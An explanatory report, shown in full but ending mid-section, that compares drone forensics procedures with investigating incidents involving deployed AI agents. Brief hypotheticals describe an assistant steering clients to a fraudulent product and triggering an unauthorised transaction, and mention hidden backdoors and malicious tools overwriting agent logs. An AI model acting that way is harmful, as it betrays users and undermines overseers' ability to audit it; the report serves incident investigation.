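# Drone forensics as a model for investigating incidents with deployed AI systems

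## What a forensic procedure is, and what a deployed AI system consists of

Digital forensics is the practice of getting information out of computers, phones and other devices in a way that somebody else can check. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) defines it as applying science to find, collect, examine and analyse data, while keeping the data intact and strictly recording who has held it. Police use it to build prosecutions, and companies use it to work out how an intruder got in or why a server failed.

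Digital forensics developed around machines that an investigator could pick up and carry away. Drones fit that model badly because the aircraft is only one of several devices holding evidence about a flight, and Mantas and Patsakis (2021), in *Who Watches the New Watchmen?*, argued that investigators still had no standard procedure for them. AI systems fit it worse because there may be nothing to pick up. An agent, for example, is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Suppose one sends a customer's savings to a fraudster. The model runs on one company's servers, another company wrote its instructions and keeps some of the records, and the customer has a chat transcript and a bank statement. Whether the procedure that drone investigators have been working towards would help in such a case depends on why each of its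 steps exists and on what evidence a deployed AI system leaves for anyone to collect.

The phrase "AI forensics" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In much of the literature, it means using AI to help investigators, for instance to sort through seized files. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it to mean investigating AI systems themselves, a usage it traces to Baggili and Behzadan. An incident with a deployed agent calls for AI forensics in this second sense, whether or not the investigators also use AI as a tool.

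### From a laptop on a kitchen table to a report

Most general guidance on digital forensics goes back to a handful of documents. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (ISO/IEC 27037, 2012) covers the handling of evidence up to safe storage, but not its analysis. ISO/IEC's *Incident investigation principles and processes* (ISO/IEC 27043, 2015) covers the whole investigation, including the preparations an organisation makes before an incident. NIST SP 800-86, a guide by Kent and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers how an organisation builds forensics into its response to security incidents. Kent and colleagues warn readers not to base a criminal investigation on it. The documents divide the work into slightly different phases, but they differ mostly in how finely they divide it, so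 one example is enough to illustrate them all.

Suppose police officers search the flat of a man they suspect of fraud, and find a laptop on the kitchen table, switched on.

Investigators start with **identification**, which means searching for anything that may hold evidence, recognising it and writing it down. The laptop is obvious, but the memory stick in a drawer and the webmail account open in the laptop's browser are easier to miss. This phase is needed because investigators won't collect what they haven't listed, and some of the evidence will be gone by next week.

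In ISO/IEC vocabulary, **collection** means gathering the physical items. Officers photograph the table, label the cables and bag the laptop. **Acquisition** means copying the data. For a laptop, the copy is usually an image, a bit-by-bit duplicate of the whole drive that includes deleted data as well as the files the owner can see. Kent and colleagues put both steps under "collection", which hardly matters for a laptop, since whoever has the machine can make the copy. The distinction matters much more when the evidence is in a data centre, because the investigator will probably never gather a physical item and must rely on acquisition alone. Acquisition then needs a broader definition, which is obtaining evidence, or a verified copy of it, from whichever device, service or company has it.

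**Preservation** means keeping the evidence in its original condition. The laptop goes into a store room and the image stays untouched. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) tells examiners to make a further copy and analyse that, because analysis will almost certainly alter the files' access times. A trial may be years off, and the defence may want its own expert to examine the same material.

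Kent and colleagues divide **analysis** into two steps: extracting the relevant items (a day's firewall log might hold millions of records, of which five matter) and drawing conclusions from them. On the laptop, an examiner might compare a forged invoice with the login times and browser history to see whether the suspect or his flatmate was at the keyboard. The invoice alone doesn't show who put it there. Williams (2012), in *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence*, compares this problem to a fingerprint on a bottle at a crime scene, which may have no bearing on the crime if somebody else could have carried the bottle there. An examiner has to establish how an item got where it was found, and may have to admit that the data don't yet support a conclusion.

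**Reporting** is necessary because a judge cannot interpret a disk image. The examiner explains what they did and found, separates fact from opinion, and describes any rival explanation that the evidence does not rule out.

### Keeping the evidence unchanged, and showing it

Most of these phases are meant to guard against tampering, or the suspicion of it, because digital data are easy to alter and an alteration may leave no trace.

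Examiners use hashing to check that a copy is exact and has not been altered. A hash function computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives, for practical purposes, a different one. The examiner hashes the laptop's drive and the image, and if the two strings match, the image is an exact copy. Anyone can hash the image again three years later, and if the string is still the same, nobody has altered the image in between.

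A matching hash is evidence that the data have not changed since the hash was computed. It does not show whether they were altered before then or were accurate to begin with. With the laptop, the period before hashing is short because the police hash the drive soon after they take it. If a company exports a log three weeks after an incident and hashes it that day, the hash cannot show whether the log was changed during those three weeks.

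The chain of custody is the documented record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it, none of which hashing can establish. Brezinski and Killalea say it should include where and by whom the evidence was found, how each holder stored it, and how each handover took place, including shipping numbers. A witness can use the record to answer a lawyer who asks how anyone can be sure that a drive is the same one that was collected.

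Brezinski and Killalea's guidelines for system administrators, published as RFC 3227 in the internet's series of technical notes, are also the usual reference for the **order of volatility**, the rule of collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. They give this example order for a typical system:

1. Processor registers and cache
2. Memory, along with the tables of running processes and network routes
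3. Temporary file systems
4. Disk
5. Logs and monitoring data held on other machines
6. Physical configuration and network layout
7. Archival media

The officers should therefore not simply switch off the laptop on the kitchen table, because its memory holds the list of running programs and open network connections, which would be lost. Even pulling the network cable is risky, since some malicious programs wipe the evidence once they detect that the machine is offline. Besides volatility, Kent and colleagues would have the investigator weigh each source's likely value and the effort needed to get it. Data from an internet service provider, for example, takes far more effort to get than data from a nearby router. Brezinski and Killalea offer their list as an example, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun have since proposed a different one for AI systems.

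The order of volatility is hard to reconcile with the best-known rule in British practice. The first principle of the digital evidence guide from the Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO) is that the police and their agents should do nothing that changes data a court may later rely on. But an officer can only copy the memory of a running laptop by running a program on it, which changes the memory, as Williams concedes. The guide's other principles deal with the consequences. Anyone who touches original data must be competent to do so and able to explain the effects in court. Somebody must keep a record of every step so that an independent party can repeat it and get the same result. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for all of it. In practice, the first principle is a strong default that investigators may depart from if they have a reason and write it down.

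In SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide* (2021), Peter Yapp, who worked on the guide's first draft in the 1990s, argued that all four principles still held, even though the text was ten years old and ACPO had become the National Police Chiefs' Council. Forensic work on crime in England and Wales now also has a statutory code, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2*, in force since October 2025. Yapp added two qualifications to the principle about repeating the work, saying that an independent party should, "where possible", get the same "or comparable" result. These qualifications matter much more for a language model than for a disk image, because a model can give two different answers to the same question.

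The ACPO guide also covers data held remotely, which bears on AI more than on laptops. Williams accepts that investigators may be unable to image data at a remote and possibly inaccessible location, and that a competent person may then have to access the original data directly. To show that two phones were in contact, Williams recommends getting call data from the phone companies rather than examining the handsets, because the companies' records are likely to be fuller and their times more reliable. So by 2012 it was already accepted in police practice that the best evidence may belong to a company that is not a suspect, and that the investigator has to ask for it.

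### The parts of a deployed AI system

With an AI system, investigators normally have to ask others for evidence. Two companies are usually involved. The **provider** develops the model and supplies it to others, mostly by running it on its own servers. The **deployer** uses the system in its own work or service. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this division with an invented case in which a financial advisory firm deploys another company's assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. The parts of such a system are easiest to see by following one client's question through it.

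The central component is the model's **weights**, the billions of numbers, set by training, that turn input text into output text. They are the closest thing the system has to a program, but nobody can read the rules from them. The weights ordinarily stay the same between requests until the provider replaces them with a new version, so the model itself retains nothing from earlier conversations, and other software has to supply whatever it needs each time.

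Some of that text is the **system prompt**, the standing instructions for the job, which at the advisory firm might limit the assistant to a list of approved products. Some comes from the **retrieval store**, a searchable collection of documents from which the software picks passages that seem relevant to the client's question. Some comes from **agent memory**, the notes the system saved from earlier sessions. The software combines all this with the client's message to form the **context window**, the full text that the model receives for one response. The context window is valuable to an investigator because it shows exactly which words the model received. It is also easy to lose, since the software builds a new one for every response and may not save the old one.

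The model then produces text. If the text is a request to use a **tool**, such as the firm's transaction system, other software checks the request against the firm's policies and carries it out. Because the model never moves money directly, a bad transfer should leave traces in at least the agent's record of the call and the books of whoever executed the transfer. The software that runs the model may also write **serving logs**, which record requests, responses and routing decisions, if somebody has switched logging on. All of these are artifacts, the forensic word for any trace a system leaves that may serve as evidence.

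| Part | Provider | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds them | Holds them only if it runs an openly released model itself | Nothing |
| System prompt | Receives it with each request; may add its own instructions | Writes and stores it | Usually cannot see it |
| Context window | Receives the finished text | Usually assembles it, and can log it | Has their own messages and the replies |
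| Retrieval store | Holds it only if it hosts storage for the deployer | Usually holds it | May have supplied some documents |
| Tools | Runs a few, such as web search | Connects the others and sets permissions | Sees the effects, such as a payment |
| Agent memory | Holds it if memory is part of its service | Holds it otherwise | Can sometimes read or edit it |
| Serving logs | Keeps logs of its own servers | Keeps logs of its own software | Nothing |

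Real arrangements are messier than the table. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention investigators who have a model's weights but not its training data, or the logs but not the system prompt. A person who runs an agent on their own computer is both deployer and user, and can hand over far more than someone typing into a bank's website. Still, no single party usually has the whole system, and the injured party has the least of it, whereas the laptop's owner had nearly everything on one drive.

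### What an investigation is for

How much of this anyone needs, and how carefully they must handle it, depends on what they want to do with the answer.

One purpose is to prove a case in a criminal court, a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing. Hashing and custody records exist mainly for this purpose. The evidence must satisfy the court's rules, and the investigator must be able to tie it to the incident. It must also be complete, not selected to favor one side. The other party will attack it, and a gap in the custody record may be enough to get a true finding rejected.

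Another purpose is to prevent a recurrence, for which the standards are looser and there is less time. A firm that suspects a corrupted document, a flawed policy check and a bad model update can fix all three in an afternoon without establishing which one did the damage. But repairs destroy evidence. Yapp describes a company that had lost two servers to an attacker and wanted both a quick recovery and an explanation. It could not restore both machines at once, so his team helped restore one and imaged the other. Recovered data showed that the attacker had come in through an open remote-access port. A company with only one AI system and one retrieval store may have no spare to preserve while it restores service.

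The last purpose is to meet a reporting duty. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect many such reports to rest on partial reconstructions. A regulator's deadline may arrive before the analysis is finished, so the provider has to report what it knows so far and how sure it is.

A single incident can easily involve all of these, and the people responding on the first day will often not know which apply. Kent and colleagues advise investigators to generally preserve evidence when it is unclear whether anybody will need it for legal purposes. An organisation cannot go back and keep a log carefully after the fact, so it is safer to do so from the start and discard the log later if nobody needs it.

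## How drone evidence is collected, and what the gap analysis found

Some of the evidence about a drone flight may be on a device the pilot is carrying or in a manufacturer's data centre, so investigators need to know what each device holds before they decide what to seize.

### Where a flight leaves its traces

Mantas and Patsakis treat the aircraft as one part of a system that also includes the ground control station (whatever hardware and software the pilot uses to fly the aircraft) and the radio link between the two.

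The aircraft's autopilot, usually called the flight controller, writes a log during flight. The log typically includes positions, altitudes, times, motor speeds, battery readings and error messages, which are often enough to reconstruct the flight. The aircraft may also hold a mission file, a route the pilot loaded in advance, which can reveal flights whose logs are missing or flights that haven't happened yet. Internal storage rarely exceeds a few tens of gigabytes, so photos and video usually go onto a removable memory card.

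The pilot on the ground uses a remote controller and normally a phone or tablet running the manufacturer's app. Mantas and Patsakis rate these devices highly as evidence because they hold most of the flight data and can lead investigators to a person. A controller may retain the pilot's inputs, the radio signal strength, the identity of the paired phone and the account's email address. The radio link leaves no record unless somebody captures the traffic, but captured packets can reveal a previously unknown server or device. Many manufacturers also let customers store logs and pictures in a cloud account.

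Because of this spread, the tablet may still have a record of the flight even if the aircraft is at the bottom of a lake. This doesn't help with the simplest radio-controlled hobby aircraft, which Mantas and Patsakis leave out because these aircraft store almost no data.

### At the scene of a crash

Two documents come closest to a common procedure. INTERPOL's *Framework for Responding to a Drone Incident* (2020) grew out of a meeting of police and drone experts in Denver. It covers the work of everyone from the first officer at the scene to the expert witness in court, and is meant as a template for each country to adapt to its own law. *Best Practices for Drone Forensics*, from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), is shorter and more technical. SWGDE issues guidance by consensus among specialists, and finalised version 1.0 in January 2022. The two documents agree on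 most points, and an invented crash shows how their advice fits together.

A camera drone hits a cyclist on a canal towpath and breaks her wrist. The drone is a DJI Phantom III Standard, a consumer model from 2015. When two officers arrive, it is lying on its side, still powered on. A man two hundred metres away with a controller and a tablet says the drone stopped responding to his controls.

The officers see to the cyclist and check that the drone isn't carrying anything dangerous. INTERPOL advises them to approach the drone from behind, so that the pilot can't watch them through the camera, and to throw a coat or net over it or tip it over so that it can't take off. They wear gloves, because joysticks and power buttons are good places to find fingerprints and DNA. They write down the serial number, any damage or modifications, and whether the power was on. SWGDE also recommends recording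 the drone's coordinates, the direction it came from, and the people and devices nearby, which in version 1.0 of its guidance include bystanders with controllers who shout that the drone is theirs.

The next decision is whether to cut the power. The officers had reason to leave the laptop running, but for a drone INTERPOL advises removing the battery, unless it is damaged or leaking, and noting the time. Whatever was in working memory is lost. That seems acceptable when the drone might injure somebody and its flight log is in permanent storage, although some of the later process models include steps to save the memory too.

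The aircraft, controller and tablet then go into separate Faraday bags, which block radio signals. Without the bags, somebody could wipe a device remotely, or a device could connect to a network and change its own data. SWGDE says few drones have a mobile internet connection but advises examiners to treat every drone as if it had one.

### In the laboratory

The laboratory registers and photographs each item and keeps the custody record up to date. The examiner then has to decide whether to switch the drone on.

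Several ways of extracting data only work on a running device. But when a drone starts up, it looks for satellites to fix its position and the time, and INTERPOL warns that each start may create a new file. In an unshielded room, the evidence would then include the laboratory's location. INTERPOL suggests using a shielded room, a signal jammer (illegal in some countries) or aluminium foil over the antennas, though it admits the foil is not foolproof.

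Clark, Meffert and colleagues (2017), in *DROP (DRone Open source Parser) your drone*, reset a Phantom III to its factory state, flew it twice around their campus while keeping their own notes of the flights, and then worked out how to recover the data. The flight logs were on a memory card inside the body, which they reached using screwdrivers, a rotary tool and a knife to cut away the glue. They concluded that examiners should remove the card by hand and leave the power off, because switching the aircraft on creates a new log file and may also delete stored data if the internal storage is full.

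The examiner in the towpath case therefore opens the aircraft and reads the card through a write blocker, which lets a computer read storage without writing to it. Imaging and hashing then work as they did for the laptop.

A drone without a removable card forces a harder choice. INTERPOL describes four levels of extraction:

- A physical extraction copies the raw contents of the storage, including deleted data.
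- A file system dump copies the files and databases, with some of what the user deleted.
- A logical extraction copies only the live data that the device presents.
- Chip-off means removing the memory chip from the circuit board and reading it directly.

INTERPOL's rule is to use the least destructive method that yields the most data. Chip-off comes last because it can destroy the device, and on recent models the examiner may recover only encrypted data. Using the test contacts on the circuit board, known as JTAG, can also permanently disable the microcontroller, so INTERPOL advises practicing on another drone first.

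### Comparing the logs and writing the report

DJI encrypts and encodes the Phantom's log files in its own format, so examiners need special software to read them. Clark and colleagues wrote a decoding tool called DROP. Before that, examiners had to rely on tools by hackers and hobbyists. The only one that could read the aircraft's own files came from anonymous authors, and a service for the tablet's files required users to upload their evidence to an unknown company's website. INTERPOL accepts that the manufacturer's software is sometimes the only way to access the data, but warns that it may send copies of the recovered files back to the manufacturer.

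A decoding error is easy to miss, since a drone has no screen to check the results against. INTERPOL therefore recommends running two different tools on the same data. SWGDE also recommends testing each tool on data whose contents the examiners know, such as the drone datasets that NIST publishes.

The examiner turns to the tablet next. Clark and colleagues found that its files recorded positions, battery levels and flight times, and that they could match this data with the aircraft's to link a user to a particular drone. In the towpath case, this ties the man to the drone and gives the examiner two records of the flight. Suppose both show the aircraft losing its satellite signal and drifting towards the path. The controller's record of the pilot's inputs shows no stick movement until the last second, which doesn't fit his story that the aircraft ignored him.

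The examiner should check the recorded positions against other sources before relying on them. SWGDE suggests using the place where the drone came down, the video, witnesses, the number of satellites in view and any other device that was tracking the flight. If the man's account includes cloud storage, it may hold another copy of the log. In some countries the examiner may log in with the credentials stored on the drone, while in others the police have to ask the company through official channels to preserve and hand over the data.

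The report should claim no more than the evidence supports. In INTERPOL's example, an examiner may write that a file has been altered, but not that the suspect altered it. Here the examiner can write that the logs record a loss of satellite signal and no pilot input until just before the impact. Somebody else has to decide whether the man was careless. The logs also don't show why the signal failed, since a bridge, a faulty receiver or a jammer could each produce the same entries.

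A published case has the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Forensic Framework for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Investigations* (Parmar and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a crashed DJI Mavic 3 Classic with damaged storage. Parmar and Chaudhary report recovering 95% of its flight data through JTAG and error correction, and they attribute the crash to a loss of GPS signal that made the autopilot malfunction. They also call a map of the signal loss clear evidence of GPS interference, but they describe no test that would distinguish interference from a faulty receiver. The log is therefore better evidence of what happened to the aircraft than of the cause.

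### What Mantas and Patsakis found missing

The towpath crash was easy to investigate because the pilot stayed, both devices survived, researchers had already taken that drone model apart, and the two logs matched. Mantas and Patsakis wanted to know what happens when investigators don't have these advantages. They reviewed the research and the main forensic standards and compared them with what a drone investigation requires, but ran no experiments for the paper.

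A drone investigation may concern an accident, a physical crime or a digital attack. Accidents include those caused by bad weather or collisions with birds. Physical crimes may be committed with a drone (smuggling, spying, an armed attack) or against one (theft, damage), and digital attacks may also use a drone or target one. The investigator has to establish which of these happened, what damage it did, when and where it happened, what the flight was for, and who was in control.

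Mantas and Patsakis rank eight sources of drone evidence: the airframe, the ground station, flight logs, media, sensors, the on-board computer, the payload and captured network traffic. Because the most useful source depends on the case, they rank them separately for six situations: a collision or crash landing, a weather accident, illegal surveillance, delivery of weapons or other goods, a cyber-attack on the drone and a cyber-attack from it. For accidents they put flight logs and media first, because the pilot's ground station should have them even if the aircraft is wrecked. They also note that pictures can reveal the target of a spying flight, and that the payload and planned route help show its purpose. Data that a commercial payload collects for its owner's business, such as a 3D survey of the ground, may have little forensic value. The rankings are expert judgement, with no figures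 on how often each source has settled a case, so they are best read as a guide to what to look for first.

Mantas and Patsakis's main finding is that none of the standards they reviewed mentions drones. ISO/IEC 27037 comes closest, with an example about vehicle systems, but it covers only the phones and computers around a drone, not the aircraft. They also name two situations that the standards don't provide for, in response to the possible objection that general procedures are meant to be general. An investigator may have to break into the device to read it, and the logs of the aircraft and ground station may contradict each other.

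If the storage is encrypted or can't be removed, the examiner may have to exploit a security flaw to gain full control of the device, which can change the data on it. Changing the data conflicts with the ACPO principle against altering evidence, and the other side could use this to challenge the evidence in court. Mantas and Patsakis add that somebody could use the same flaw to plant evidence.

Logs can contradict each other for innocent reasons, such as GPS error. An ordinary GPS receiver is accurate to about 1.5 metres, a differential one to 40 centimetres and the best type to about one centimetre, so the position on the pilot's screen is not exactly where the aircraft was. Logs can also conflict because somebody edited one of them, or because of GPS spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts false satellite signals and the aircraft records a place it never visited. No standard specifies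 which device's log an investigator should rely on. Sometimes the police cannot compare logs at all, because they have only the aircraft or only the controller.

Most drones, according to Mantas and Patsakis, don't check cryptographically who sent a command. If a drone on a planned route suddenly turns towards an airport, the log may record the turn without showing that the pilot ordered it. The lack of authentication also makes logs easier to forge. Although encrypted storage can lock investigators out, authenticated commands give them an audit trail they can trust and protect the drone from hijackers.

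Mantas and Patsakis overstate the danger of switching the drone on. They write that doing so will erase the previously recorded flight log, but they cite Clark and colleagues, who found only that it may delete data when the storage is full. According to SWGDE's guidance, some popular models delete older logs to make room for new ones when their log storage is full or nearly full. The crash log is the newest, so it should be among the last deleted unless somebody leaves the drone running for a long time. The risk is greater in a smuggling case, where the earlier flights may be the ones that matter. An examiner who followed the usual routine for phones, which involves turning the device on, could still destroy evidence without making any mistake by the standards of phone forensics.

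The variety of formats is another problem. DJI had more than 70% of the market when Mantas and Patsakis wrote, but the rest was split among many makers whose platforms each need their own tools. Researchers have mostly worked on popular models one at a time, and the maker's next product may make their methods obsolete.

Cloud data adds a legal problem because a provider may keep one customer's logs on servers in several countries. INTERPOL says even the provider often can't tell which server or country holds a given piece. A provider may also decline to help. Mantas and Patsakis cite Apple's dispute with the US government over the San Bernardino gunman's phone as an example.

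### Who could close the gaps

Mantas and Patsakis call for manufacturers and the other parties to act together, but they don't assign each gap to a particular party. The sorting in this table and most of the remedies are this report's own.

| Who could close it | Gap | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Commands carry no proof of who sent them, and logs are easy to forge | Authenticate commands and log entries |
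| Manufacturers | Reading the storage may require exploiting a flaw | Provide a lawful way to read it without changing it |
| Manufacturers | Switching on creates a new log and may delete old ones | Add a start-up mode that writes nothing |
| Manufacturers | Log formats are proprietary | Publish the formats or share a common one |
| Operators | The only copy of a log is on a missing or broken device | Back up logs after each flight |
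| Operators | A badly calibrated GPS receiver logs wrong positions | Calibrate it before take-off |
| Regulators and standards bodies | No standard covers forced access or contradictory logs | Write one |
| Regulators and standards bodies | Cloud data crosses borders, and rules on using stored passwords differ | Agree on a legal route for requests |
| Investigators | Phone routines can damage drone evidence | Train on drones and rehearse on the same model |
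| Investigators | Aircraft and controller disagree | Check both against video, witnesses and the crash site |

Investigators can do the least by themselves. They can train, rehearse and compare sources, but none of this lets them read an aircraft's encrypted data or authenticate a command after the fact. Mantas and Patsakis also give priority to manufacturers, and want them to adopt common practices from other platforms. They say little about operators, which seems an omission, because a company that flies drones for a living could back up its logs at little cost, without waiting for a manufacturer or a legislature.

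### How standardised the field has become

Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2021. Mantas and Patsakis found no SWGDE guidance aimed at drones when they wrote, but SWGDE had a final version of such guidance within a year. Its draft version 1.2, released for public comment in March 2024, updates the advice and adds a new source of evidence from a regulator.

The new source is Remote ID. Under a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, most drones flown in the United States must broadcast a serial number or session identifier, the aircraft's position, altitude and speed, the control station's position, the time and any emergency status. SWGDE gives 16 March 2024 as the compliance date and compares the broadcast to a digital licence plate. Police can ask the FAA to match the number to a registered owner. For the towpath crash, Remote ID could have supplied a flight record that did not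 depend on the man's devices, if someone within range was recording. It doesn't cover most drones under 0.55 pounds, and it doesn't prove who was holding the controller. A regulator, rather than a forensic laboratory, created this evidence by requiring the aircraft to transmit it.

SWGDE is less worried about the rest than Mantas and Patsakis are. It considers the analysis of drone data "virtually no different" from the analysis of a hard disk or a phone, and blames the apparent difference on a shortage of tools that can read the files. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the gaps Mantas and Patsakis list arise before the analysis, when the investigator is trying to obtain the data or decide whether to trust it. The gaps that depend on manufacturers have changed less. SWGDE warns in both versions of its guidance that manufacturers may be reluctant to help and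 may not be forthright about what data their devices hold.

Academics have produced many process models for drone forensics. *Research Challenges and Opportunities in Drone Forensics Models* (Al-Dhaqm et al., 2021) reviews the existing ones and proposes another. The new model starts before any incident, with a record of how a drone and others like it normally behave, which investigators can later use as a baseline. It also includes live acquisition, which means collecting data while the drone is still running.

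Four years later, Alhasan and Othman (2025), in *Extraction of Common Processes of the Investigation Models*, counted 22 models, including the one by Al-Dhaqm and colleagues. Each model had two to five steps, for a total of 83. They grouped the steps by purpose and kept the common and important ones: identification, data acquisition, preservation, data analysis and reporting.

Counting 22 models overstates the disagreement. Several of the "models" are the methods of laboratory studies, which include steps no investigator would perform on an exhibit, such as resetting the drone to factory settings or creating a test scenario. The five surviving steps are also close to the general phases that investigators already used for laptops. Alhasan and Othman nonetheless conclude that NIST's general framework is inadequate for drones and that the field has no standardised one. Their result suggests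 that the outline was never in dispute, and the harder question is what an examiner should do within each step.

The guidance differs at that level. INTERPOL tells officers to remove the battery at the scene. Al-Dhaqm and colleagues want live data collected as soon as possible, and Parmar and Chaudhary want examiners to capture active logs and temporary telemetry that may disappear when the drone loses power. An officer who finds a drone still running can't follow all of this advice, and no document with authority over the others resolves the conflict.

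Parmar and Chaudhary's framework, published in January 2026, is among the more ambitious. It combines logs, media, app data and cloud backups, flags signs of tampering, and replays the flight in a digital twin, a simulation built from the drone's own data. They report recovering up to 92% of the evidence and reconstructing timelines with up to 95% accuracy. These figures come from four case studies on a single DJI model, the Mavic 3 Classic, and the paper doesn't explain how they established the true contents of a damaged or wiped device for comparison. The framework may well work on that model, but they say others would need new parsers, which is another instance of the format problem.

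*Cyber threat in drone systems* (2025) reports a 2024 online survey of drone operators, forensic analysts, security specialists, regulators and academics. Only 20% agreed that current drones are adequately equipped for forensic investigation, 19% that they have tamper-proof logging, and 17% that drone data would be legally admissible. The paper gives the number of valid responses as 100 in some places and 87 in another, and the researchers chose whom to approach instead of drawing a random sample. Because 72% of respondents reported little or no awareness of the security risks specific to drones, their answers on admissibility are better evidence of low confidence than of what courts do. The researchers also propose a framework, which they have not yet tested on a working drone.

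The general process of drone forensics is therefore standardised, as is much of the work at the scene. Two competent police forces would probably seize the towpath drone in much the same way. Their laboratories might then recover different data, depending on the drone's model, the tools they own and how much the manufacturer has disclosed. SWGDE still describes a wide disparity in what the tools can read. The guidance is also voluntary, since INTERPOL's framework is a template and SWGDE's documents are recommendations.

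## The view that the procedure largely carries over

Drone forensics has an agreed outline, but many of the details change with each model of drone. On one view, investigators of AI incidents should expect the same. They can keep the outline, and they mostly lack knowledge of where each system stores its records. Researchers can supply that knowledge one system at a time, as they did for drones.

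The main argument for this view is that AI systems are computer programs. A program reads files, writes logs, opens network connections and stores settings, and examiners have decades of practice finding these traces. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) makes this point while sorting AI evidence by how hard it is to obtain. Staeves and colleagues considered adding a category for artifacts that nobody could acquire without a new technique, but left it out because none of their sample cases needed it. They doubt that such a case exists, since AI systems leave artifacts "in the same places as non-AI computer programs".

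Baggili and Behzadan (2019) started from a similar idea in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, where they proposed AI forensics as a subfield of digital forensics concerned with evidence about failures in AI systems. They wanted its methods to meet the *Daubert* standard, under which US federal courts consider whether an expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, whether its error rate is known, and whether the relevant scientists accept it.

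Baggili and Behzadan divided the field by where the evidence comes from. Training forensics covers the data, objectives and settings that developers used to build the model. Substrate forensics covers the hardware and software that the system runs on, and they call it essentially ordinary digital forensics. Application forensics covers the product around the model, including usage and login logs. Model forensics covers the model itself, such as whether somebody swapped it for another or hid a backdoor in it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun still find this division useful, but note that it includes little on retrieval stores or agents' action records. Those omissions don't weaken the view much, because retrieval stores are databases and action records are logs.

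Baggili and Behzadan drew an analogy with computer forensics in general, and Staeves and colleagues began with models of how companies develop AI. None of these researchers based their argument on drones, but the comparison helps their case because drone investigators have already had to extend the laptop procedure to a machine that acts in the world and leaves its records on several devices.

### The drone procedure applied to an agent

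Suppose a two-person architecture practice runs an agent on a rented server, and both partners send it requests from their phones. One day, the drawings for an old project disappear from the server. A responder trained in drone forensics could adapt most of the steps to this case.

| With a drone | With the agent |
|---|---|
| Record the serial number, damage and power state | Record the software version, model, settings and connected tools, and whether the agent is in the middle of a task |
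| Put the aircraft in a Faraday bag | Suspend the agent's credentials and block its outgoing connections |
| Leave the power off | Don't restart, update or patch the software |
| Image the memory card and hash the image | Snapshot the disk, agent memory and retrieval store, export any logs held elsewhere, and hash every copy |
| Seize the controller and tablet | Preserve the partners' chat histories and ask the provider to keep its records |
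| Compare the aircraft's log with the tablet's | Compare the agent's transcript with the records of the tools it used |
| Report what the pilot's controls did, and leave carelessness to others | Report which command ran and what came before it, and leave blame to others |

Suspending the agent's credentials does more than a Faraday bag, because it also stops the agent, which may have more jobs scheduled. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers can exploit agents, puts revoking credentials first in its checklist, followed by blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queued work, and taking snapshots of the sandboxes (the closed-off environments in which an agent runs code). The responder should also save the logs, the conversation history, the retrieved passages and the agent's memory.

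Simply shutting down the agent is riskier. Amazon Web Services (2026) warns that this can corrupt downstream systems, and that cutting off a retrieval store can take a working service offline. A shutdown could, for example, leave a payment run half-finished. Someone who knows the business has to identify which parts can safely stop.

Isolating a system can also change the evidence. SWGDE tells officers who use a countermeasure against a drone, such as a jammer, to note when they switched it on and off, because it may have caused the drone's erratic behaviour in that period. The same applies to an agent whose credentials are suspended at 10:40. Its log will then fill with failed requests, and an examiner who doesn't know about the suspension could mistake them for part of the incident.

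Guidance for AI incidents already includes much of this procedure. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, tells responders to make forensic copies before they contain an incident, preserve the state of the retrieval database, copy the model weights, document each containment step and maintain the chain of custody. But its containment measures for a system with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. A responder who took these steps before making the copies would destroy some of the best evidence, much as an officer might by restoring a drone to its factory settings.

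The rule against switching on a drone has a close parallel for AI agents. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and found that it deletes log files more than 24 hours old whenever it starts up or somebody changes the logging settings. In the version they studied, an agent that had run for a week without a restart might therefore still have a week of logs, and restarting it would delete most of them. Restarting is also the first thing many people would try. AgentDFIR, a small open-source tool for collecting evidence from agents, takes the rule further and never runs a suspect program, even to check its version number.

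Copying the data is often easier than with a drone. The architects' server has no glued casing to open or memory chip to unsolder, and if it is a virtual machine, the hosting company can usually copy its disk while it is paused. AgentDFIR can also import evidence responders have collected with KAPE or Velociraptor, two tools they already use on ordinary computers.

However, an agent's evidence may be no more trustworthy than a drone's. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* reported that drone logs were easy to forge, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents. Most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Agents could protect their logs as operating systems can, with strict permissions or by letting programs add entries but not change old ones. Until they do, a tool or add-on may have changed a log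 before the responder copies and hashes it.

### What the OpenClaw study found

For this view to hold in practice, an examiner with ordinary tools must be able to find something useful. Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw is the best test of this so far. OpenClaw runs on its user's own machine, takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can send emails, control a browser and run commands on the computer. The model usually runs elsewhere, so OpenClaw sends each request to a provider such as Google and acts on the reply.

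Gruber and Hilgert first read the program's source code to see where it might keep data. They then copied the disk of a clean Linux virtual machine and carried out one action at a time, such as installing OpenClaw, sending it a message or adding a calendar event, copying the disk again after each. A script compared each copy with the one before and listed the files that had appeared, vanished or changed. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had done. Clark and colleagues had worked on the Phantom drone in much the same way, with a factory reset and two flights of their own.

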